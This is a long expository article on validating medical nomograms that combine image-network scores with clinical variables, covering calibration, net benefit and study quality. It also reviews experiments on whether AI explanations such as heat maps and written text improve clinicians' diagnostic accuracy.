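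Thirty terms are a lot to read, and a ten-term version could not be shown to keep the same 90%. The method also does not help with scans, because a single pixel has no meaning that a doctor could check on a scale. A chart built on an image network therefore still has to show D as one line.

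## Checking that the nomogram is accurate and adds something

A nomogram gives an exact-looking percentage even when the regression behind it is poor. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers of a medical prediction model report its AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. A nomogram that includes a network score also needs to be compared with the score alone, because the other inputs may not improve the predictions.

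### Start with patients from somewhere else

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as applying a model, exactly as its developers specified it, to patients whose data were not used to build it. For this kind of nomogram, the team has to freeze both the network and the regression coefficients, because refitting the coefficients on the new patients would produce a new nomogram.

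Splitting one hospital's patients at random is a weaker test, because the model can use the same shortcuts in both groups. Results can change a lot elsewhere. Balachandran and colleagues describe a nomogram from their own hospital that estimates whether breast cancer has spread to further lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.77 at first, but in other groups of patients it ranged from 0.58, not much better than guessing, to 0.82.

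A lower AUC doesn't always mean that the regression is wrong. Patients who differ widely are easier to rank than patients who are all borderline, so a clinic that sees only difficult cases will measure a lower AUC even if every predicted risk is correct. The team therefore has to check the predicted risks directly.

### Are the percentages right?

One way to check them is to fit a small regression to the new patients:

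logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

This is the formula for Platt scaling again, with the nomogram's risk as the input. The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. If a is 0 and b is 0.72, the woman in the worked example, whose predicted risk was 88%, has an actual risk of 81%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 2% has an actual risk of about 6%.

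A team also needs the ratio of observed to expected cases, because a model can have a good slope and a poor ratio, or the reverse. Riley and colleagues used 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The ratio was 1.01, so the total number of deaths was almost exactly as predicted, but the slope was 0.72. A model that predicts the return of breast cancer had the opposite problem. Its slope was acceptable at 1.10, but the observed risk was 27% higher than predicted.

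A calibration plot shows where the errors are. It has the predicted risk along the bottom and the observed risk up the side, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many researchers plot only ten dots, one for each tenth of the patients. In the heart attack data, nine of the ten dots fell below a predicted risk of 20%, and the overestimates were worst at much higher risks, where there were no dots. A smooth curve through all the patients revealed these overestimates, but they may not have mattered much in practice, since doctors are more likely to change their decisions at risks of around 5 to 10%, where the model was well calibrated.

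A reliable calibration curve requires far more patients than most nomogram studies have. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a covid-19 model that was perfectly calibrated by design. Where the model predicted a risk of 5% or less, the studies' curves showed observed risks from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%.

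A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUC and calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for the specific model. For the covid-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that 347 patients are enough for an AUC confidence interval 0.1 wide, but a slope interval 0.3 wide requires 949. In simulations for another model, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that about 100 events gave an average interval 0.09 wide for the AUC but 0.46 wide for the slope. A study large enough to estimate the AUC quite precisely can therefore still be too small to show much about calibration.

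Calibration can also worsen over time. Balachandran and colleagues mention a colon cancer nomogram based on patients treated between 1994 and 2005. Deaths from the disease have since fallen by 2.9% a year in the same registry, so the nomogram would tend to overstate a new patient's risk. Refitting a and b on recent patients can correct this drift, but the team then has to check the corrected nomogram on a further set of patients.

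### Why passing the Hosmer–Lemeshow test means little

Many nomogram papers rely on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to check calibration. The test sorts patients by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and compares the expected number of cases in each group with the observed number. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test didn't detect a misfit, though researchers often take it as proof of good calibration. In a small sample, the test can miss a large misfit.

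Riley and colleagues advise against the test because its p-value depends on the sample size and an arbitrary choice of groups, and doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* also notes the test's poor power and prefers the calibration intercept and slope.

A nomogram can pass the calibration test on little evidence. In *Prediction of solid pseudopapillary tumor invasiveness of the pancreas*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 35 validation patients, or three or four for each of ten groups. The p-value was 0.057, just above the cut-off, and they described the nomogram as well calibrated.

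Two other papers also report the calibration slope, so readers can see what the test missed. In *A radiomics–deep learning nomogram integrating intratumoral and peritumoral DCE-MRI features*, the combined breast cancer model passed the test in the internal test group with a p-value of 0.115, but its slope was 0.818. The paper acknowledges the drift and calls for recalibration and external validation. *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain* reports a p-value of 0.765 for its nomogram for pain after lung surgery and describes the calibration as excellent, although the slope in the validation group was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.02. That interval is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with logits about twice as large as they should be.

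### Net benefit

The AUC and the calibration slope don't show whether using the nomogram would lead to better decisions. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It starts from a threshold t, the predicted risk at which a doctor would act, for instance by ordering a biopsy. Among n patients, TP is the number above the threshold who have the disease, and FP is the number above it who don't. Then

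net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The last factor sets the cost of a false positive. A doctor who orders a biopsy at a risk of 20% is willing to do four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels a quarter of a cancer found. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and t is 0.2:

| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
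| Follow the nomogram | 90 | 200 | 0.090 − 0.200 × 0.25 = 0.040 |
| Follow a clinical model | 85 | 210 | 0.085 − 0.210 × 0.25 = 0.0325 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nomogram's net benefit is 0.0075 higher than the clinical model's. Per 1,000 patients, that is equivalent to finding 7.5 more cancers with no extra unnecessary biopsies, or avoiding 30 unnecessary biopsies without missing another cancer. The hospital therefore has to run the network on about 133 patients for a gain equivalent to finding one more cancer. That is worthwhile if the patients are having the scan anyway, but perhaps not if the hospital orders the scan only to fill in the nomogram.

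A decision curve shows the net benefit over a range of thresholds. Riley and colleagues advise agreeing on that range with doctors and patients beforehand, because otherwise a team can pick the part of the curve where its model looks best. Their breast cancer model had a positive net benefit up to a threshold of 79%, but below 38% it was no better than treating everybody.

At low thresholds, it is hard for a nomogram to improve on treating everyone. When t is 5%, biopsying everyone in the example has a net benefit of 0.053, and a nomogram has to avoid 19 unnecessary biopsies to make up for each cancer it misses. Balachandran and colleagues describe a study of 2,130 patients in which two prostate cancer nomograms had this problem. The nomograms had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.67 and similar calibration. At thresholds below 30%, however, neither was better than a biopsy for everyone and one was worse,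 so neither would have helped a man who would want a biopsy at a risk of 15%.

Poor calibration also reduces net benefit if it moves patients across the threshold, as the overestimates of the NICE Framingham heart model would.

### What published nomograms have added

To measure what a nomogram adds, a team has to compare it with a model that uses only the clinical variables and one that uses only the image score, testing all three on the same new patients. Researchers usually compare the AUCs with the DeLong test, which accounts for the models being tested on the same patients.

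*A CT-based interpretable deep learning signature for predicting PD-L1 expression* (Han, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional network trained on CT scans of bladder cancer to predict whether the tumour has PD-L1, a protein whose presence helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. The paper's nomogram is the only one of the six compared here that uses deep learning.

The other five use hand-crafted image features (radiomics). Fixed formulas measure brightness, shape and texture inside an outlined area, and a statistical model combines the measurements into a score. Ren and colleagues used such a score to predict whether a rare pancreatic tumour is invasive. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrast-enhanced computed tomography-based radiomics nomogram for predicting HER2 status*, predicted another treatment target in bladder cancer. Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting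 p53 Status in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas Using MRI‐Based Radiomic Model*, predicted a gene mutation in brain tumours.

Ius, Polano and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Clinical-Radiomics Nomogram for Predicting Post-Surgery Functional Improvement*, estimated which patients with an aggressive brain tumour would manage daily life better after surgery. Keranmu, Aizezi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model based on multimodal MRI radiomics*, distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

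The table gives AUCs in the test patients, with 95% intervals where the papers report them.

| Study | Image score | Training and test patients | Clinical variables alone | Image score alone | Nomogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Deep learning | 127 and 63, from different hospitals | 0.528 (0.398–0.655) | 0.857 (0.745–0.932) | 0.857 (0.745–0.932) |
| Ren and colleagues | Hand-crafted | 79 and 35, random split | 0.797 (0.674–0.910) | 0.839 (0.716–0.944) | 0.867 (0.759–0.959) |
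| Peng and colleagues | Hand-crafted | 100 and 24, random split | 0.621 (0.400–0.843) | 0.814 (0.642–0.986) | 0.857 (0.707–1.000) |
| Keranmu and colleagues | Hand-crafted | 76 and 34, random split | 0.726 (0.568–0.879) | 0.989 (0.960–1.000) | 0.989 (0.960–1.000) |
| Li and colleagues | Hand-crafted | 51 and 27, one hospital | | 0.810 (0.786–0.834) | 0.929 (0.898–0.960) |
| Ius and colleagues | Hand-crafted | 157 in all, one hospital | | About the same as the nomogram | 0.760 |

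Only Han and colleagues tested their nomogram at another hospital, where its performance matched the network score's to three decimal places. Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were also identical. They conclude that the clinical variables have limited value for predicting PD-L1, which may be true, but their training results suggest another explanation. The network score separated the training patients perfectly, with an AUC of 1, so the nomogram probably just ranks patients as the network does. Fitting the nomogram to out-of-fold scores would have been a fairer test of the clinical variable.

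The nomogram significantly outperformed the clinical model, but that model used a single CT measurement and was barely better than chance at the second hospital. Han and colleagues published calibration curves for the network score but not for the nomogram. So the only deep-learning nomogram in the table gives doctors no measured advantage over the network score alone.

Ren and colleagues write that their nomogram surpassed the simpler models, but none of the differences in the validation group was statistically significant. That group had only 35 patients. Based on the reported percentages, at the chosen cut-offs the nomogram found 12 of the 13 invasive tumours and the model based on two ordinary CT signs found 10, with five false alarms each. Another 35 patients could easily have favoured the simpler model. The AUC of the CT signs rose from 0.653 in the training patients to 0.797 in the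 validation patients, and since models don't normally improve on new patients, much of that rise is probably chance.

Peng and colleagues' nomogram did not improve significantly on the image score either (AUC 0.857 versus 0.814, P = 0.095). Both AUCs are probably too high, because the researchers tried eight kinds of model and kept the one with the best AUC in the 24 test patients. Chance likely raised that model's AUC. The test AUCs ranged from 0.561 to 0.814, and the model with the best training AUC (0.952) had the lowest test AUC.

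The near-perfect figures for Alzheimer's disease (the nomogram's training AUC was 0.998) come from an easy comparison. To enter the study, patients had to score 26 or lower on a short test of memory and thinking, and healthy volunteers had to score 27 or higher, so that test alone would have had an AUC of 1 in these people. Keranmu and colleagues also excluded anyone with another likely cause of dementia, although telling those causes apart is much of a memory clinic's job.

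Adding two blood measurements to the image score corrected the classification of one healthy person out of 34. The study's decision curve is also a poor guide to ordinary practice, because 44% of the participants had Alzheimer's disease, a share the researchers set by choosing whom to include.

The brain tumour study by Li and colleagues reports the largest gain, from 0.810 to 0.929. But this compares the best single image score with a nomogram that combines age and three image scores, from the tumour, the swelling around it and both together. Combining the three scores without age might account for most of the improvement, but the table of results omits the comparison needed to show what age adds. The nomogram's interval, 0.898 to 0.960, also looks far too narrow for 27 patients, only about seven of whom lacked the mutation. A standard approximation gives roughly 0.83 to 1.

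Ius and colleagues' nomogram did no better than the image score alone, and its AUC fell from 0.825 in the training patients to 0.760 in validation. The regression includes how much of the tumour the surgeon removed, which nobody knows before the operation, yet the researchers suggest that their approach could help with the decision to operate. Riley and colleagues warn against this mismatch, because a model for use before surgery can only use information available before surgery.

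These studies are too small to settle whether clinical variables improve on the image score alone. With a few dozen test patients, a real gain of 0.03 in AUC would usually fail to reach significance. A hospital that already has the image score would need better evidence of a gain before adding clinical variables.

### How sound the wider literature is

All six studies are small even for their field. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 radiomics models from seven leading radiology journals in 2023, excluding studies that used only deep learning. The median study had 223 patients, 150 of them for training. Only 12 of the 116 models met all three sample-size criteria that Riley and colleagues proposed to limit overfitting, and the median shortfall was 268 training patients.

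Even this count was lenient, because Zhong and colleagues considered only the features in each final model, a median of 14, and not the hundreds that researchers had typically tried first. Of the 116 studies, 59 tested their model on patients from another place and 68 gave some measure of calibration.

Reviews that assess the risk of bias are mostly critical. *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma* (2026) rated 18 of 25 kidney cancer studies as high risk, mainly because they had too few patients for the number of variables or hadn't validated the model elsewhere. Ten showed a calibration curve, but none reported a slope, an intercept or an observed-to-expected ratio that the reviewers could combine across studies.

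*Current status and quality of radiomics studies for predicting outcome* (2024) reviewed 16 stroke studies and found 14 at high risk of bias, although seven of the 16 had used outside data. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction* (2024) reviewed 26 studies on predicting a genetic marker in brain tumours and found a high or unclear risk of bias in 16. It concluded that such models don't predict the marker accurately enough for clinical use.

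A study's quality rating depends partly on the checklist used. The same 25 kidney studies had a median score of 76.4% on METRICS, a quality score designed for radiomics, but 36% on the older Radiomics Quality Score. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,574 publications in which the median Radiomics Quality Score was 31%, although scores improved strongly over time. *CT-Based Radiomics in the Characterization of Solid Renal Tumors* (2026) used METRICS and rated 40 of 47 studies good or excellent. A paper can score well for careful image processing and still have too few patients for its regression, so the risk-of-bias rating is probably a better guide for a nomogram.

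Readers also can't judge a model if the paper leaves out necessary details. The TRIPOD checklist lists what a prediction study should report, including calibration and discrimination with their confidence intervals, and TRIPOD+AI extended it to machine learning in 2024. Zhong and colleagues found that only four of the 116 studies they reviewed had used TRIPOD. *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Malignant Transformation of Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders* (2026) found that three of 16 studies referred to either TRIPOD+AI or a similar checklist for medical imaging. Seven of the 16 had some external validation, one was prospective, and none had registered its plan in advance.

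Most of these figures come from nomograms built on hand-crafted features, so they may not hold exactly for nomograms built on a deep network. There is little reason to expect better results from a deep network, though, because the regression stage is the same and a network has far more parameters to overfit than a texture formula does.

### Nomograms and doctors

A decision curve assumes that doctors follow the nomogram whenever its predicted risk crosses the threshold. It doesn't show whether they decide better with the nomogram than without it, and there is little evidence on that question. Balachandran and colleagues discuss a 2002 review that covered 22 comparisons between nomograms and doctors, as well as two experiments in which doctors made predictions from written case descriptions. The reviewers concluded that nomograms were superior, but Balachandran and colleagues found that nomograms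 did better than doctors in only 13 of the 22 comparisons.

Those wins were measured only by AUC. A nomogram can rank patients better than a urologist does and still lead to the same biopsies, if both put the same men above the threshold. The comparisons also tested the doctor and the nomogram separately, although in a hospital the doctor would use the nomogram. She might then do better than either alone, because she knows things about the patient that the nomogram leaves out, or worse, for example if she adjusts its prediction for a fact it already includes.

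These comparisons predate deep-learning nomograms, and the six studies in the table compare their charts with other models, not with doctors. Balachandran and colleagues consider the definitive test to be a trial that randomises patients to decisions made with or without the nomogram, but think this is impractical for every new chart. They also found little research on whether patients understand the results.

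A reader study, in which doctors assess past cases, is cheaper. For a nomogram built on a network, the study should include a group of doctors who see the clinical facts and the network's score but not the chart. If they decide as well as doctors who see the full nomogram, the benefit comes from the network, and the hospital doesn't need the chart.

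## Testing whether explanations make diagnoses more accurate

Heat maps and written explanations need the same comparison group as a nomogram: doctors who see the network's prediction without the explanation.

### The three-arm experiment

In the full version of the experiment, clinicians diagnose the same set of cases under three conditions, or arms: with no AI, with the network's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. The total gain in accuracy then has two parts:

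(AI with explanation − no AI) = (AI alone − no AI) + (AI with explanation − AI alone)

The effect of an explanation is the difference between clinicians' accuracy when they see the AI's prediction with an explanation and their accuracy when they see the prediction alone. If a study compares "AI with explanation" with "no AI" instead, the effect of the prediction is counted as part of the effect of the explanation.

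In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they had a reasonably accurate model and its heat maps, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It rose by 2.9 points with the same model and no heat maps, so the heat maps account for 1.5 points, about a third of the gain.

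The cases also have to include some that the model gets wrong. If the model is right in a share q of the cases, then

overall effect = q × (effect when the model is right) + (1 − q) × (effect when it is wrong)

An explanation that only persuades doctors to follow the model more often will raise their accuracy in any study where the model is nearly always right. It will also lead them to follow more of the model's mistakes, but researchers will miss this harm unless they include enough cases the model gets wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

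Researchers can compare the arms in two ways. They can show every doctor each case three times, first alone, then with the prediction, and then with the explanation added. This keeps differences between doctors out of the comparison, but it also gives doctors a second and third look at the scan. Or they can randomly assign doctors to separate groups, which avoids the repeated looks but requires many more doctors.

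In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then read them again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The paper presents the improvement as an effect of explainable AI, but this design can't establish that. The radiologists had already seen every image once, which could explain the speed and some of the gain in accuracy. A patch of colour on a nodule also shows that the network suspects cancer there, so a heat map conveys the network's prediction as well as an explanation.

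Experiments on explanations also tend to have too few readers. In a study of neurosurgeons described below, the doctors' individual scores with AI help had a standard deviation of about seven points. With that much spread, an experiment comparing separate groups would need roughly 200 readers in each for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Few experiments come close, so a non-significant result often means that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

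### Heat maps for brain tumours and breast lesions

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to judge 25 brain MRI scans. Each scan showed a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the doctors had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from the lower grades. For each scan, the doctor first answered alone, then could revise the answer after seeing the network's prediction and again after seeing a heat map.

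The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the network's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. Only the gain from the prediction was statistically significant (P = 0.002, compared with P = 0.35 for adding the heat map). The network alone scored 88.0%, about the same as the doctors with its help.

Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful of the 16 methods they had compared, so the heat map's poor results weren't due to a careless choice of explainer. After seeing the prediction, the doctors changed their answers only where it disagreed with them, so the first gain doesn't seem to come from the extra look at the scan. They made 44 changes, 36 of them correct. The heat map led to 13 more, nine correct and four wrong.

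Jin and colleagues also published how often the doctors and the network agreed, and those counts allow the results to be split by whether the network was right:

| | Doctor alone | With prediction | With heat map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Network wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

When the network was wrong, seeing its prediction lowered the doctors' accuracy by nine points, and adding the heat map raised it by only one. The bottom row is based on just three scans, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, if heat maps exposed bad predictions, the improvement should have appeared in these cases. Jin and colleagues think the maps helped so little because they marked a location without showing which clinical feature the network had found there. The doctors rated the maps' agreement with their own judgement at 6.1 out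 of 10 on average, but they disagreed widely about individual maps.

Many of them also had little interest in the maps. About two-thirds asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, and they were more likely to want one when the network disagreed with them. A product could therefore show the map only on request or after a disagreement.

This is an early result, from doctors recruited in 2021 and 2022, but the study is one of only eight out of 51 that Ud Din and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on diabetic eye disease that also found no further gain from heat maps.

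*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested radiologists on breast lesions in BI-RADS category 4, which are suspicious enough to need a biopsy. Here too, a heat map alone did not improve their accuracy, and they considered it the least useful kind of help. When they had both a heat map and a number showing the algorithm's certainty, accuracy rose by 2.8 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.0).

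The certainty figure probably accounted for most of the effect, since it also most strongly influenced whether the radiologists changed a diagnosis. They found the heat maps unintuitive because the colour lay mainly along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking at features of the lesion itself. The network may really have used the border, in which case the maps were faithful but failed because the radiologists didn't know what to do with them.

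### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested the main safety argument for explanations, that a doctor who sees bad reasoning will reject the prediction. They trained some models to be systematically wrong. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

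According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed nine written cases with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. They assessed the first two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these, 73%, served as the baseline. The next six cases included predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

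The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Healthcare Dive reports the difference as 2.3 points, presumably from unrounded figures, and notes that it was not significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

Jabbour had expected the opposite, because the team had chosen maps that it considered obviously wrong. One possible reason for the failure is that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted collarbone alone that the model has estimated the patient's age. She would have to work out what the map shows and what that implies about the prediction, during a web survey with six AI-assisted cases. The participants were also younger than average and worked on general hospital wards. Radiologists might have noticed sooner that the maps didn't highlight the lungs,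 but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Skin photographs: physicians and lay people

The largest recent experiment covers both doctors and the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who built the endometrial cancer nomogram.) The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants received one of four kinds of help:

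- the prediction with the model's confidence,
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map,
- the prediction with similar images that had the same diagnosis,
- the prediction with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

The lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole in 12 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two for everybody. Average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. These are the changes in percentage points for each kind of help:

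| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made correct predictions more helpful and wrong ones more harmful, and text had the largest effect on both. Text's lead in the last column depends on the mix of ten correct predictions to two wrong ones. Compared with the prediction alone, text added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, text would do worse than the prediction alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

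The average also weights all mistakes equally. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry and a visit to the doctor but is worth less than catching a melanoma. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes how a wrong answer can cause trouble later, when the doctor has to talk a convinced patient out of it as well as make the diagnosis.

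The physicians had a much harder task, which was to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the most of any kind of help, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, the least. The difference between the two was not significant (P = 0.268). Its 95% interval runs from text being about 21 points worse to about four points better, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations make physicians less accurate than the prediction alone, but it does make a large benefit from this kind of text unlikely.

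Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author, who explains that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

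That may be partly right, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so misleading AI predictions couldn't make them much less accurate. They also turned down a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases, yet even with the prediction alone the physicians' first answer was right only about 37% of the time. With AI help, their top three answers included the right one about 60% of the time on average, so many of them probably ranked their own diagnosis first and the AI's lower.

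A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence that expertise matters, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. But it doesn't cancel the 11-point drop in accuracy in the *JAMA* experiment, where clinicians started at 73% and their accuracy had much further to fall.

### Sleep recordings, where explanations did better

Most of these tasks require one decision about one image, but sleep specialists have to search a whole night of brain waves and other signals for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight professionals on about 12 hours of recordings each. They worked with no AI, with an opaque AI that only marked events, and with a transparent one. They had the AI either from the start or as a check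 after scoring the recording themselves.

The transparent version showed which signals had led the network to mark an event. When the professionals used it as a final check, their median performance at finding individual events was about 30% better, in relative terms, than with the opaque version. They needed more time, and most preferred AI help from the start, but seven of the eight would adopt the system with few or no changes.

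It is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations, though it comes from only eight people. The transparent version also displayed the network's confidence and its threshold for marking an event, so the attributions may not explain the result. As in the breast study, the confidence display could have mattered more.

The result is also harder to interpret because experts often disagree about arousals, and Kraft and colleagues scored the professionals mainly against the annotation standard used to train the AI. Anything that persuades people to accept the AI's events will tend to raise their scores against that standard, even if another sleep laboratory would mark the events differently. The researchers sensibly repeated some comparisons against a consensus of the human scorers, which doesn't favour the AI in the same way.

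The task may still partly explain the better result. A professional checking a marked event can look at the highlighted signals and decide whether the pattern is there. A neurosurgeon already knows where the brain tumour is, so a map that highlights it gives her nothing to verify.

### Boxes, examples and text on chest X-rays

Some experiments compare several explanations but don't test doctors working without AI. They can show which explanation works best, but not whether the doctors would have been more accurate unaided.

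Kraft and colleagues cite one of these, by Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was correct on six and wrong on two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, which the researchers call a local explanation. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison, which they call a global or prototype explanation.

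When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes were also quicker to use. When the advice was correct, the boxes helped radiologists only if the AI's reported confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high.

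These results are probably close to a best case for boxes, because the AI was simulated and radiologists drew the boxes and picked the typical examples themselves. A real Grad-CAM map, which often misses the lesion, would be harder to use. Every physician saw one explanation or the other, so the experiment couldn't show whether either was better than a diagnosis with no explanation.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did compare explanations with a prediction alone. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 with only a prediction, 20 with an added Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with an added short text explanation, and 20 with both. The network wrote the text in the style of a radiology report, and the researchers fixed the network's accuracy at 70%.

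The four conditions did not differ significantly overall. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map and 7.3 points lower than with both. Text offset this loss when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because people accepted a poor text more readily than a poor heat map.

Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was, regardless of whether the prediction was right. Explanations helped when their quality matched the prediction's, for example when a bad explanation helped participants notice a bad prediction. In these matching cases, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When the quality didn't match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In one example, the network wrongly predicted bleeding in the lungs, and its explanation, which the radiologists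 had rated highly, misled the participants.

An odd-looking explanation can therefore help a doctor notice a bad prediction, although the *JAMA* experiment with biased models shows that it doesn't always do so. Kayser and colleagues may have had more attentive participants, because they asked them after every case how useful the explanation was and doubled the pay of the top fifth.

The participants were poor judges of what helped them. They preferred explanations that included text and ranked heat maps last on average. They also thought the model with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had set both to the same accuracy.

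### Step-by-step text for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report the most encouraging result for written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image, and typed in their answers. One group had no AI help. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the fourth step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

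Compared with no AI, the bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5 points, but neither gain was significant. Step-by-step text raised it by 12.2 points, which was 7.2 points more than the bare diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

But the groups didn't all get the same diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases with step-by-step text, 75% with the diagnosis alone and 65% with the first entry on the ranked list. One more correct answer in 20 cases could raise the radiologists' accuracy by as much as five points even if they never read the reasoning.

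Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats in two ways. Step-by-step text kept its advantage in a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step text and 95.8% with the ranked list. The researchers point out that this stricter comparison also drops the cases where the format could have made the most difference. It still suggests that the ranked list did badly overall partly because its top answers were worse.

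They argue that step-by-step reasoning works by letting radiologists spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time with step-by-step text, 25% to 31% with the bare diagnosis, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list. The benefit of step-by-step text over the bare diagnosis was mainly that radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses.

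A hospital choosing a product might not care why the step-by-step version did better, since it would get the improved diagnoses and the text together. But a cleaner test of the explanations would keep the diagnoses the same and show the step-by-step text with only some of them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Subtracting the effect of the prediction alone puts several of these results on one scale:

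| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Change compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Neurosurgeons | Heat map | +0.8 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Heat map | +0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Text | +2.9 |
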